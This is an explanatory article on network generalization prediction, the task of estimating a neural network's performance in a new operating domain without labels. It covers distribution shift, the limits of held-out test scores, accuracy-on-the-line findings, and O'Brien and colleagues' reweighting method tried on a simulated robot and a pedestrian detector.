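# Predicting how a neural network will perform in a specific operating domain

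## What is network generalization prediction?

Network generalization prediction (NGP) is the task of estimating how well a trained neural network will perform in conditions that differ from those it was tested in. The estimate is made before the network is used in the new conditions and without labelled test data from them. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts its internal numbers (weights), often millions of them, until its answers on the examples are mostly right. Generalization is the extent to which its answers stay right on other data, which NGP aims to quantify.

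Suppose a company builds a camera system for cars, with a network that finds pedestrians in the images. The company tests the network on images from American roads, in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian, and counts how many pedestrians the network finds. It then wants to sell the system in Germany without retraining the network. It has no German images with boxes, and drawing boxes is slow and expensive, so it wants to use the American results to predict what share of pedestrians the network will find in Germany. O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021) named this task in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*. They tried almost exactly this prediction, with test images from across the United States and a second collection from 50 German cities, and their prediction was roughly ten percentage points too high.

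Their reason for wanting such a figure came from safety engineering. Engineers check ordinary safety-critical software by tracing each requirement to a piece of code, testing the branches of that code and reading it for mistakes. These checks are hard to apply to a network, because its requirements exist only implicitly, in labelled examples, and nobody can find a fault by reading its weights. An engineer can still check how well the network performs, provided that the performance figure is for the intended operating domain and is available before the product is deployed.

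### Basic terms

A label is the correct answer that someone has attached to an input, such as "melanoma" or "benign" for a photograph of a skin lesion, or hand-drawn boxes around the pedestrians in a street scene. The network's answer is its output, and a loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the label. In the pedestrian study, the loss was 0 for each pedestrian the network found and 1 for each one it missed. A pedestrian counted as found if the network gave its box a confidence above 0.5 and the overlap between that box and the hand-drawn one was more than half of the total area they covered.

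Recall is the share of the objects present that the network finds. When each loss is either 0 or 1, recall is one minus the average loss, so an average loss of 0.3 means a recall of 70 per cent. False alarms do not affect recall. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they judged missing a pedestrian more dangerous than trying to avoid someone who is not there.

A context feature is a describable property of a situation, such as brightness, weather or type of road. The testing domain is the set of conditions that the labelled test data cover, with how often each occurs in them; the operating domain is the same thing for the place of use. With f for the network, x for an input, y for its label and ℓ for the loss, the quantity that NGP is after is the expected loss

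E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with the pairs (x, y) drawn from the operating domain.

An ordinary test estimates the same expression with (x, y) pairs from the testing domain. The expression is harder to estimate for the new domain because y is missing, and sometimes x is too.

Engineers of automated vehicles use a similar-sounding term, the operational design domain, which safety standards for driving systems rely on. It means the conditions that designers built a system for, such as motorways only or any road in dry weather. An operating domain also includes how often each condition occurs, which can greatly affect performance. For example, a detector might have a recall of 80 per cent by day and 50 per cent at night, with an operational design domain that allows both. With the same network and operational design domain, overall recall would be 77 per cent where nine in ten pedestrians appear by day,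 but 65 per cent where half of them appear at night.

A neural network works in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last layer turns its list into the output. The list that enters the last layer is called the embedding, and it is the network's final internal description of the input. *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction* (O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) examined several image classifiers, including two designs with embeddings of 4,096 numbers per image and one with embeddings of 1,664.

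### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the testing and operating domains in the inputs, the labels, or the relationship between inputs and labels. Researchers usually name shifts according to which probability distribution changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a person detector tested mostly in daylight and then used on winter evenings receives darker images, but a person in a dark image is still a person. The detector's performance may or may not fall. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (Arnold, Boston and colleagues, IBM Research, 2020) points out that such a change is fairly easy to detect but does not necessarily reduce accuracy, so an alarm based only on the inputs goes off too often.

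Label shift is a change in the class frequencies, P(y), while each class looks the same as before. Suppose that 10 per cent of lesions are melanomas at the clinic that supplied the test images, but only 1 per cent are among the users of a phone app. A network that catches 80 per cent of melanomas and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless lesions at the clinic will have the same two rates among the app's users. Its accuracy rises from 93.5 to about 95 per cent, because it does better on harmless lesions and the app's users have proportionally more of them. But 64 per cent of the lesions it flags at the clinic are melanomas, compared with only 14 per cent among the app's users. Whether the shift did harm depends on which of these figures the user cares about, so that is the figure to be predicted.

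Under concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a music-streaming service, where a model uses records of subscribers' activity to flag those likely to cancel. At first, a record full of zeros comes from someone who has lost interest. Then a fault in the data pipeline fails to match some users with their listening history and writes zeros for them too, so a record full of zeros now often belongs to a loyal customer who is as active as ever. Customers' behavior hasn't changed, only how it is recorded, but because the model receives only the record, the effect is the same as a concept shift.

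The fault and a real fall in activity look much alike in the inputs. Leest and colleagues simulated both and applied a standard estimator, importance weighting, which gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble cases that have become common. After a real fall in activity, its estimate of the model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct) was off by 0.01 on average. After the fault, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed. The model was an ensemble of decision trees rather than a neural network, but the argument does not depend on the type of model. Estimators of this kind commonly rely on P(y | x) staying the same, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

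O'Brien (2022), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, the doctoral thesis that gathers the NGP work, instead separates shifts in the labels from shifts in context, where context is everything about an image apart from its label. Correcting for label frequencies is routine when people train networks. Correcting for context is harder because images don't come with a list of their properties, and nobody knows beforehand which properties affect the network. Her calculations from context features assume that the network's average performance in any given context is the same in both domains, and that only the frequencies of the contexts differ. A concept shift breaks this assumption, as does a new camera if the camera is not among the listed features.

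### What one may know about the new domain

Sometimes one knows only how often each condition occurs in the new domain. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble et al., 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car's network that is tested in Palo Alto and will be used in Seattle. Weather records give a reasonable estimate of how often it rains in Seattle, without anyone taking photographs there. If the makers know how the network performs in rain and in sunshine, they can reweight their Palo Alto test results to match Seattle's weather. This takes little effort, but someone must have recorded the conditions for every test image, and the recorded conditions must be the ones that affect performance. The published trials were also easier than the Seattle example, because O'Brien and colleagues worked out how often each condition occurred in the German cities with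 the help of boxes that people had already drawn around the pedestrians. A company new to the country would not have those boxes.

A company might instead drive a car with a camera through Munich and collect images without any boxes. These images are an unlabelled target sample, and a performance figure computed from them is a label-free estimate. They reflect things that a weather table leaves out, such as the properties of the lens or where pedestrians tend to appear in the frame when pavements are laid out differently. O'Brien and colleagues give this as their reason for switching from known frequencies to images in 2022, when they began to estimate performance from where the new images fall among the embeddings of the test images. This approach requires collecting images in the new domain before launch, and it can miss a concept shift because the images have no labels.

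Without frequencies or a sample from the operating domain, we cannot predict a single performance figure for it, but we can still estimate how badly the model might perform. O'Brien cites work by Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria that uses one fixed evaluation set to identify the shifts that would hurt a model most, giving a worst case over a range of possible domains. For some products, a worst case may be more honest than a single figure anyway, because drivers can switch on certain commercial systems in any conditions, so the maker does not choose the operating domain.

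### History and names

In 2019, O'Brien and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, Villanova University and the functional-safety firm exida published a paper on the problem, though they did not yet call it NGP. They defined a network's "dependability" as the probability that it completes its task without causing harm under stated operating conditions. A task failure leaves the job undone without causing harm, while a harmful failure breaks a safety constraint, whether or not the job gets done. Every outcome is either a success, a task failure or a harmful failure, so the three probabilities add up to one, and the researchers aimed to predict all three for new conditions. They described the problem as previously unaddressed, which was too strong a claim for machine learning in general, since Alaiz-Rodríguez and Japkowicz had published *Assessing the Impact of Changing Environments on Classifier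 Performance* in 2008.

In 2020 Arnold and colleagues at IBM wrote that performance prediction was "rarely talked about" as a way to manage the risk of models in production. They observed that researchers had built many methods for judging how confident a model should be in a single output, but had used them to filter out doubtful outputs. Averaging well-calibrated confidences over a batch of new data would also estimate the model's accuracy on it. They proposed training a performance predictor on the old labelled test set and then running it on recent unlabelled traffic, for instance before a move to another region. In the paper, they did not measure how well this works.

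In *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020) studied detection at the smaller scale of single objects. They ran three detectors on street images from Boston and Singapore and described each object by properties such as size, distance, rotation and time of day. Then they trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) to predict from 15 such properties whether a detector would find a given pedestrian, car or bicycle. Size mattered most, and recall ranged from zero for the smallest objects to almost 90 per cent for larger ones. They wanted to explain misses and find hard test scenes. Predicting a detector's performance across a whole country would also require the frequency of every combination of properties. O'Brien and her co-authors made those frequencies central when they named NGP in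 2021.

A second line of work began at about the same time in computer vision. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) introduced "automatic model evaluation", or AutoEval, the task of estimating a classifier's accuracy on an unlabelled test set with the same classes. This is NGP with an unlabelled target sample, restricted to classification. Yet O'Brien and colleagues present their 2022 embedding method as the first NGP method to work from unlabelled images alone, and their review of earlier work leaves out AutoEval. Work on AutoEval seems to overlook NGP as well. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compare ten algorithms that, by their account, include almost all the practical ones, but none comes from the NGP papers.

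The problem has since gained other names. *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021) treats "label-free model evaluation" as another term for AutoEval, and *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) still uses it. The term is slightly misleading, since only the data under evaluation lack labels and the estimator is still built with labelled data. "Unsupervised accuracy estimation" and "unsupervised model evaluation" refer to the same problem, but the second can also cover model selection, which is not part of NGP. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) uses it both for estimating one fixed model's accuracy on several unlabelled datasets, as in NGP, and for picking the best of several models for one dataset.

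The closest term is "out-of-distribution performance prediction", which Yu and colleagues use. Their definition, however, allows a method to return either an estimate of performance or just a score that rises and falls with performance, and more of the published methods return a score. Such a score could help the car company choose among ten detectors for Germany, but the company would still not know whether the best one finds 60 per cent of pedestrians or 90.

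## Why is a held-out test score not enough?

In a held-out test, developers set aside part of their labelled data, train the network on the rest, and then measure how often it is right on the part it has never seen. A network that has merely memorized its training examples does badly on this test. But both parts of the data come from the same source, so the score is an average over that source's conditions, weighted by how often each occurs there. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) call the guarantee from a small test error narrow, because it covers only new samples from exactly the same distribution.

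Suppose that a network is right on 95 per cent of images taken by day and 70 per cent of images taken at night. If nine in ten test images are daytime ones, its score is

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 per cent.

In an operating domain where 60 per cent of the images are night images, its accuracy is

0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80 per cent.

Only the mix of day and night has changed, yet the error rate has risen from 7.5 to 20 per cent.

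A larger test set from the same source does not make the score accurate for a different domain. With 1,000 test images, the score of 92.5 has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to 0.16, but the score is still 12.5 points too high for the second domain. The extra images also reduce the margin for night images alone from about 9 points to 0.9, but that helps only someone who can reweight the results, as in the Seattle example.

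Theory offers a guarantee for new domains, but a weak one. Write D for the testing domain, D′ for the operating domain and acc for accuracy. Then, for any network f,

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where d can be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any one event. In the example, that event is "the image comes from the day", with a probability of 90 per cent in one domain and 40 in the other. The distance is therefore 50 points, and the guarantee is that accuracy in the new domain lies somewhere between 42.5 and 100 per cent. Nobody could decide whether to launch a product on that basis.

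### Shortcuts that a held-out test rewards

In the day and night example, the network works as intended but performs worse in some conditions. A held-out test can also miss a defect in what the network has learned. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a photo collection in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A network trained on it may treat any animal on grass as a cow. The held-out photos come from the same collection, so this rule works on them too and raises the test score. Researchers call the link between grass and cows a spurious correlation because it helps classify these photos but has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow.

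*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) distinguishes two ways a network can fail on data unlike its training data, using hair colour as an example of an irrelevant feature. When everyone in the training data had black hair, the network became less confident about people with grey hair. When hair colour was correlated with gender in the training data and the correlation was reversed in the test data, the network's outputs flipped too. The second failure is worse because the network is confident in its wrong answers.

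The held-out score can even rise while the network gets worse for use elsewhere, so a developer who sees only that score may mistake the change for an improvement. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment with buses and trucks in which the researchers controlled how closely colour was linked to vehicle type. When they raised the strength of that link from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2 per cent on a test set with the same bias, but the detection score for trucks fell by 21 per cent on a test set without it.

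### A drop between hospitals

Camelyon17-WILDS, a tissue classification task, shows how far performance can fall on medical images. Each input is a small patch of a tissue slide from a breast cancer patient, and the network must decide whether the patch contains any tumour. The training slides come from several hospitals, and the external test slides come from a different one. Most of the difference between the training and test slides comes from how each hospital stains and scans them.

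Miller and colleagues trained a range of networks and some simpler classifiers on this task, then compared their held-out accuracy with their accuracy at the new hospital. Models with a held-out accuracy of 95 per cent scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 per cent there. Since the task has two possible answers, 50 per cent is no better than guessing. A high held-out score therefore can't distinguish a network that would be usable at the next hospital from one that would be worthless there.

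The spread remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, so chance variation between runs does not fully explain it. First training the networks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, did not make the held-out score more informative. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to add variety, reduced the spread but did not remove it. Part of the spread may come from the test data. Patches from one slide look alike, so thousands of patches may amount to far fewer independent examples. A simulation with other images supported this explanation.

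### How NGP differs from related tasks

Several research fields deal with networks in unfamiliar conditions, and it is easy to suppose that one of them already supplies the missing figure.

Domain generalization tries to train networks that perform well on data unlike their training data. If it succeeded completely, NGP would be trivial, because a network would perform equally well everywhere and its held-out score would apply in any domain. So far it has not. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven image collections under equal conditions and found that carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) traces most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation and reports that large gaps remained on natural shifts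 even for methods that excelled on artificial ones. Yu and colleagues give the lack of progress in training as a reason to predict the performance of existing networks instead. As O'Brien and colleagues pointed out in 2019, even a better training method does not show how well the resulting network will do in a specific place, such as Seattle.

Out-of-distribution detection flags individual inputs that are unlike the training data. A network trained only on cats and dogs will label a bird as one or the other, and a detector should flag the bird first. The share of flagged inputs is a useful warning, but it doesn't estimate accuracy, because a network can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. Suppose a detector in the day and night example flags every night image. It then flags 60 per cent of all images in the new domain, but the network is wrong on only 20 per cent because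 it is right on most night images. The detector also misses the tenth of the errors that occur by day.

Error prediction flags single outputs that are probably wrong. A perfect method would also solve NGP, because one could count the flags, but a perfect NGP method would not necessarily solve error prediction. Suppose a network errs on 20 per cent of night images, and all we know about an image is that it was taken at night. Its output is more likely right than wrong, so we would flag none of the night images, even though we could predict their overall error rate exactly. O'Brien and colleagues tried both tasks in 2022 with the same map of a network's embeddings, on 15 combinations of network and new data set. To predict single errors, they discarded outputs in regions of the map where most test images had failed. This gave a better F1 score than keeping every output in only five of the 15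 cases, mostly ones where the network did badly.

"Performance prediction" also has a different meaning in neural architecture search, where a program looks for a good network design among thousands of candidates. Training every candidate would take too much computation, so researchers estimate how accurate each untrained network would be after training. They usually mean accuracy on held-out data similar to the training data.

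### The case for a separate research task

O'Brien and colleagues concluded in 2022 that network generalization prediction (NGP) "warrants more attention". They point out that companies already sell pedestrian-detection systems and apps that screen skin for melanoma, which must work in uncontrolled environments. Networks often perform worse in such environments, and robust training has not reliably prevented this. People commonly assume that a network will perform as well in a new domain as it did on the held-out test set. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used the held-out result as their naive baseline, and they report that their own predictions were consistently closer to the network's actual performance.

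They also wanted more than a single score, so their method reports the share of new images that fall outside anything the tests covered. A large share would mean that a company has run too few tests, or the wrong ones. Fairness is another reason to look beyond the held-out score. Public collections of skin images contain few pictures of darker skin, so a high score may be a poor guide to how well the app works for patients with dark skin. If these patients' images fall outside the tested region, the company could discover this and label some of those images before the app harms anyone.

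This is a good reason to want the figure, but the usefulness of the research also depends on how accurate the predictions are and how much labelled data from the new domain would cost. Labels for a melanoma app are expensive because someone has to establish what each lesion really was. A company has less need of a prediction if a few workers could label enough images in a week.

### Is held-out accuracy a good guide after all?

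Miller and colleagues found strong evidence that networks with better held-out scores tend to do better on data from elsewhere too. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data against its accuracy on data from elsewhere. For many shifts in the data, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. Changing the network's design, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but hardly ever off it. A critic could argue from this that a company can pick the best network by its held-out score and needs no further method.

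The lines are straight only after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, so that the step from 98 to 99 per cent is longer than the step from 50 to 51. R² measures how well a line fits the points, and ranges from 0 when the line explains none of the variation to 1 when every point lies on it.

| Held-out data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in nearly the same way | 0.997 |
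| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in nearly the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from other camera traps | 0.881 with ImageNet pretraining, 0.536 without |
| CIFAR-10 | The CIFAR-10 test images with random noise added | 0.44 |
| Camelyon17 tissue patches | Patches from another hospital | No precise line |

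For the upper rows, the critic is largely right about choosing a network. Someone who wants the best of ten satellite classifiers for next year's images should take the one with the highest held-out score, which requires no extra work. Miller and colleagues draw the same conclusion, provided that the shift in question has such a line. They conjecture that, for shifts of this kind, accuracy in the new domain stays within one percentage point of the value on the line, so two networks whose values on the line are less than two points apart could still rank in the opposite order there.

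A ranking is not a level, however. The line has the form

new accuracy = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + offset),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation. Take two networks with held-out accuracies of 95 and 90 per cent, and an offset of zero. If the slope is 0.7, they reach 87.5 and 81.5 per cent in the new domain. If it is 0.4, they reach about 74 and 70. The better network wins both times, but a hospital that requires 85 per cent should buy it in the first case and refuse it in the second. Held-out scores alone reveal neither the slope nor the offset. The direct way to find them is to test several networks on labelled data from the new domain, and anyone with such data could simply test the network they mean to use. (A related method, agreement on the line, tries to recover the line from unlabelled data.)

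A developer also has to know which line a network falls on. Many developers take a network that someone else has trained on a broad collection of images and adapt it to their task. On the satellite images, such networks fell on the same line as those trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different line, and a network's position also depended on a training setting.

### When the line breaks

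Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why lines appear. Each of two classes is a cloud of points in a high-dimensional space, and a classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. In the new domain, the clouds may move closer together, spread out and shift in a random direction. When the space has very many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the direction that any given classifier relies on, so the random shift hardly matters. The other changes affect all classifiers by the same rule. The slope of the line is the factor by which the distance between the clouds changes, divided by the factor by which they spread.

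The explanation holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. The cow and camel case doesn't meet this condition, because images of cows on beaches lack the grass that many networks would be using to recognize cows. The networks that rely most on grass would then score highest on the original test set and lowest on the beach images.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks with higher held-out accuracy can do worse on data from a different setting. The researchers took satellite images, built in a link between the region and the correct label, and gave images wrong labels with a probability of 0.5. They then trained more than 400 networks and tested them on images without the link. Among networks that had memorized the whole training set, including the wrong labels, higher held-out accuracy went with lower accuracy on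 the new images. The relationship was positive, as usual, when there were no wrong labels, and positive but weaker for networks that had not fully memorized the noisy labels. In an experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the relationship was also positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were.

Their explanation uses a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Some features carry the signal, while the rest are nuisance features with no bearing on the label. To fit a wrong label, the classifier has to put weight on nuisance features that happen to single out that example. This may cost little on held-out data. In the new domain the nuisance features shift, and if the shifts tend to push against the classifier's weights, many small pushes add up. For an input that the classifier has put in the positive class, the probability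 that the shift overturns the decision is at least

1 − e^(−Γ), with Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Here k is the number of nuisance features in use, and τ and M are bounds on the smallest and largest weights on them. γ is how strongly the average shift opposes those weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the highest total that the classifier gives to any input. With τ, M and σ all equal to 1, γ at 0.5 and C at 5, the probability is at least 46 per cent for 20 nuisance features and at least 94 per cent for 40.

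This is also why more training data from the same source can lower accuracy in a new domain. If the rate of wrong labels stays the same, a larger dataset contains more of them to memorize, so the classifier comes to rely on more nuisance features. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, larger training sets always raised held-out accuracy, but when some labels were wrong, they lowered accuracy in the new domain.

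These experiments prove that the relationship can reverse, but they used extreme conditions. Few developers would accept a dataset with such a high rate of wrong labels, and the researchers deliberately created the link between region and label. The natural shifts in the table are better evidence of what usually happens, unless the datasets they come from are unrepresentative.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark is misspecified if models' accuracy on held-out data closely tracks their accuracy after a shift in domain, a pattern called accuracy on the line. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a network's reliance on spurious correlations, and show that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they examined still show the pattern,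 so they conclude that these data sets do not contain the harmful shifts that researchers use them to study. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

The argument about what the benchmarks fail to test is convincing, but a company whose new domain resembles the satellite case can still rely on one of the lines. To do so, the company would have to know beforehand that no important shortcut will stop working in the new domain, and it cannot learn this from its held-out test.

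Even where held-out accuracy predicts accuracy across a new domain as a whole, it may not do so for particular groups within it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the new-domain data of common benchmarks for groups of examples on which the relationship reverses. Salaudeen trained thousands of models for this search, according to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems. Some of the groups made up more than half of the data, and the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy within a group was as low as −0.9. Among chest X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with diseases of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest cavity.

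A search for patient groups in which the ranking of networks reverses will find some by chance, so finding them proves little. These reversals are harder to dismiss because they are large and make medical sense. For a clinic that mostly treats patients from one of these groups, that group is the operating domain, and the network with the highest held-out score could be the wrong one to buy.

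## Can old test results be reweighted for a new domain?

The 80 per cent figure in the day and night example came from reweighting, which means measuring performance in each condition separately and averaging the results according to how often each condition occurs in the new domain. Reweighting needs no labels from the new domain and can be very accurate, but the requirements for that accuracy are easier to meet in a simulation than on a street.

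### The formula

Call one combination of context features, such as "night, rain, city street", a context, and write c for it. The average loss over a whole domain equals the average loss within each context, weighted by how often that context occurs. For the operating domain O,

expected loss in O = Σ p_O(c) × g_O(c),

where p_O(c) is the share of cases in O that belong to context c, g_O(c) is the network's average loss on those cases, and the sum runs over all contexts. This is always true, but nobody can measure g_O(c) without labels from O. O'Brien and colleagues therefore put g(c) in its place, the average loss on the test cases that belong to c:

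predicted loss in O = Σ p_O(c) × g(c).

The prediction is right only if the network's average loss within each context is the same in both domains, the tests cover every context that occurs in O, and we know how often each context occurs in O.

The requirement of equal loss within each context is the hardest to check. Suppose a network finds 80 per cent of pedestrians on lit streets at night and 50 per cent on unlit ones, and two thirds of the night-time pedestrians in the test set were on lit streets. Its recall for "night" is then 70 per cent. In a rural district with no street lamps, its recall at night will be 50 per cent, so the formula will overestimate night-time recall by 20 points. Splitting "night" into "lit" and "unlit" corrects the error, but only if someone thinks of street lighting and has recorded it for the test images.

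Even when all the requirements hold, the prediction can be much less precise than the original score. With 900 day images and 100 night images, the overall score of 92.5 per cent had a margin of error of 1.6 points. The reweighted score of 80 per cent has a margin of about 5.4 points, nearly all of it from the 100 night images, which now count for 60 per cent of the result. A company that knows its next market will be darker should therefore spend its labelling budget on more night images from its old market.

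### A trial on a simulated robot

In 2019 O'Brien and colleagues tried the formula on a simulated robot, in a set-up whose design practically guaranteed that all the requirements were met. The robot moves five inches forwards or backwards every second along a 50-inch line, and has 100 seconds to reach a goal. An obstacle crosses the line from the side, 25 inches from the robot's base. Three numbers describe each scenario: the obstacle's speed (0 to 10 inches per second), the time it starts to move (0 to 10 seconds) and the position of the goal (0 to 50 inches). A small network, trained by trial and error with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, controls which way the robot moves.

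The researchers ran 100,000 test scenarios spread evenly over these ranges. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 90.35 per cent of them. In 4.18 per cent it fell short but hit nothing, which is a task failure, and in 5.47 per cent it hit the obstacle, which is a harmful failure. The researchers then divided each of the three ranges into ten equal parts, giving 1,000 cells with about 100 tests each, and calculated the share of successes, task failures and harmful failures in every cell. Replacing the average loss in the formula with each of these shares in turn gives three predictions, one for each outcome.

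The failures were concentrated in certain conditions, so the overall score is a poor guide to performance in others. All the task failures happened with obstacles moving at 0.8 inches per second or less, because the network had learned to wait until the obstacle had passed, and a slow one left too little time afterwards. All the collisions happened with goals at 38.47 inches or beyond. The first new set of conditions had goals only between 0 and 30 inches, and the second only between 30 and 50. All the collisions fell in the second range, which held 40 per cent of the tests, so the formula predicts no collisions in the first set and about 13.7 per cent in the second, compared with 5.47 per cent in the original tests.

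In the third and fourth sets, the obstacle speeds followed a bell curve centred on 3 inches per second. The goals were spread evenly from 30 to 50 inches in the third set and followed a bell curve centred on 35 inches in the fourth. The researchers ran 100,000 new simulations for each of the four sets, and all the predictions were within two percentage points of the observed shares.

The predictions were less accurate for the bell curves because the cells are wide enough for the mix of speeds within a cell to change. The cell for the slowest obstacles covers 0 to 1 inch per second, and task failures occurred at speeds of 0.8 or below. In the tests, 80 per cent of the speeds in that cell were in the failure range. Under the new bell curve, about 86 per cent were, which changed the cell's average outcome. This error could not affect the first two sets, because their ranges end exactly at cell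 borders and their scenarios are spread evenly within each cell, so only chance variation could make those predictions inaccurate.

The trial therefore checks the arithmetic well, but it is only weak evidence that the method works on real images. The researchers chose the new frequencies themselves, so they knew them exactly, and apart from some simulated sensor noise, three numbers described everything that mattered about a scenario. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can assume such a complete description in an unconstrained environment, where two images from the same context can have different outcomes.

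### Choosing which conditions to count

A street scene has many more than three properties, and using too few of them as context features hides differences such as whether a street is lit. But if each feature has ten possible values, three features give 1,000 contexts and six give a million. Most companies have far fewer labelled images than that, so using too many features leaves most contexts untested. In 2021 O'Brien and colleagues proposed a procedure for choosing a small set of features, which they called the context subspace.

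The first step ranks the features by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps in guessing another. For the loss L and a feature C it is

I(L, C) = Σ p(ℓ, c) × log [ p(ℓ, c) / (p(ℓ) × p(c)) ],

summed over all pairs of a loss ℓ and a feature value c. It is zero if the network fails equally often whatever the value of the feature. The feature with the highest mutual information goes into the subspace first. Each later choice is the feature with the highest value of

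I(L, candidate) − Σ I(chosen feature, candidate),

where the sum runs over the features already in the subspace. The subtraction is there to avoid choosing two features that carry the same information, such as brightness and time of day.

This subtraction can be too large. In the day and night example, knowing the time of day gives only about 0.04 bits of information about whether the network errs, because errors are rare and happen in both conditions. But the time of day shares about 0.47 bits with a brightness reading that fully reveals it. Once brightness is in the subspace, a feature that overlaps with it even slightly can have a negative score, while a feature unrelated to both brightness and failure scores zero and so ranks higher. The researchers show that their score is close to a more exact measure when the features are independent and the new one is highly informative about the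 loss, but features of street scenes are often related.

The second step is to choose how many features to keep. The researchers split the test set at random into two halves, measured the average loss for each context in one half, and combined those averages with the other half's context frequencies to predict its overall loss. They did this 50 times for each number of features from one to six and kept the number with the smallest average error. In principle, the error falls as useful features are added and rises again when too many contexts have no tests.

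Using three features gave the lowest average error, 0.63 percentage points. However, both halves of the test set come from the same domain, so their overall losses are nearly equal anyway. With 11,653 pedestrians in the test set and a recall between 50 and 70 per cent, assuming that both halves have the same recall would give an average error of only about 0.7 points. The procedure can show when there are too many contexts for the available data, but it is a poor way to find out which features matter when the domain changes, because the domain never changes during the selection.

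### Contexts without tests

Take a domain with 36 per cent day images, 54 per cent night images and 10 per cent images of snow. The network is right on 95 per cent of day images and 70 per cent of night images, and nobody has tested it on snow. Day and night together contribute

0.36 × 95 + 0.54 × 70 = 72 percentage points

to its accuracy. Snow can add anything from nothing, if the network is always wrong on it, to 10 points, if it is always right. The test results place its accuracy somewhere between 72 and 82 per cent, and no cleverer calculation on the same data can narrow that range without a further assumption.

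Leaving out the snow and dividing by the 90 per cent that the tests cover gives 80 per cent. This assumes that the network does as well in snow as it does on average in the other conditions. O'Brien and colleagues instead assign the maximum loss to every untested context, so they would predict 72 per cent. This is the better choice for a safety case, because snow cannot bring the true figure below 72. But someone who sees only "72 per cent" cannot tell whether the network is poor and needs improving, or the tests are incomplete and need some labelled images of snow. Reporting the full range, 72 to 82 per cent, would make this clear.

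### Predicting how many pedestrians a detector finds

The researchers tried the whole procedure on Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector that others had trained. The data came from Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD), a collection of road images from across the United States. They used 10,000 images as the test set and the other 70,000 to construct new domains. Each pedestrian had nine context features: time of day, weather, scene type, image brightness, brightness of the box around the pedestrian, whether the pedestrian was in the road, and the number of people in the whole image, in the road, and outside the road.

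Image brightness ranked first, followed by whether the pedestrian was in the road and the type of scene. Time of day ranked only fifth, probably because brightness already covers much of it. The researchers divided brightness into ten bands and combined these with the two pedestrian positions and three types of scene (city street, residential or highway) to make 60 contexts.

They then formed four new domains by combining day or night with small or large groups of pedestrians, where a large group had five or more, and predicted recall separately for pedestrians in the road and outside it. The observed recall ranged from 47 to 87 per cent, so any single figure, such as the overall recall on the test set, must be wrong by at least 20 points in one of these cases. The predictions were wrong by about 0.5 to 2.5 points for pedestrians outside the road and by 2 to 5 points for those in it, apart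 from one case with a much larger error.

That group covered pedestrians in the road at night in large groups, and it contained only one image. Recall measured on one image is a very poor guide to the network's performance, so the large error is only weak evidence against the method. A small error would have been weak support too.

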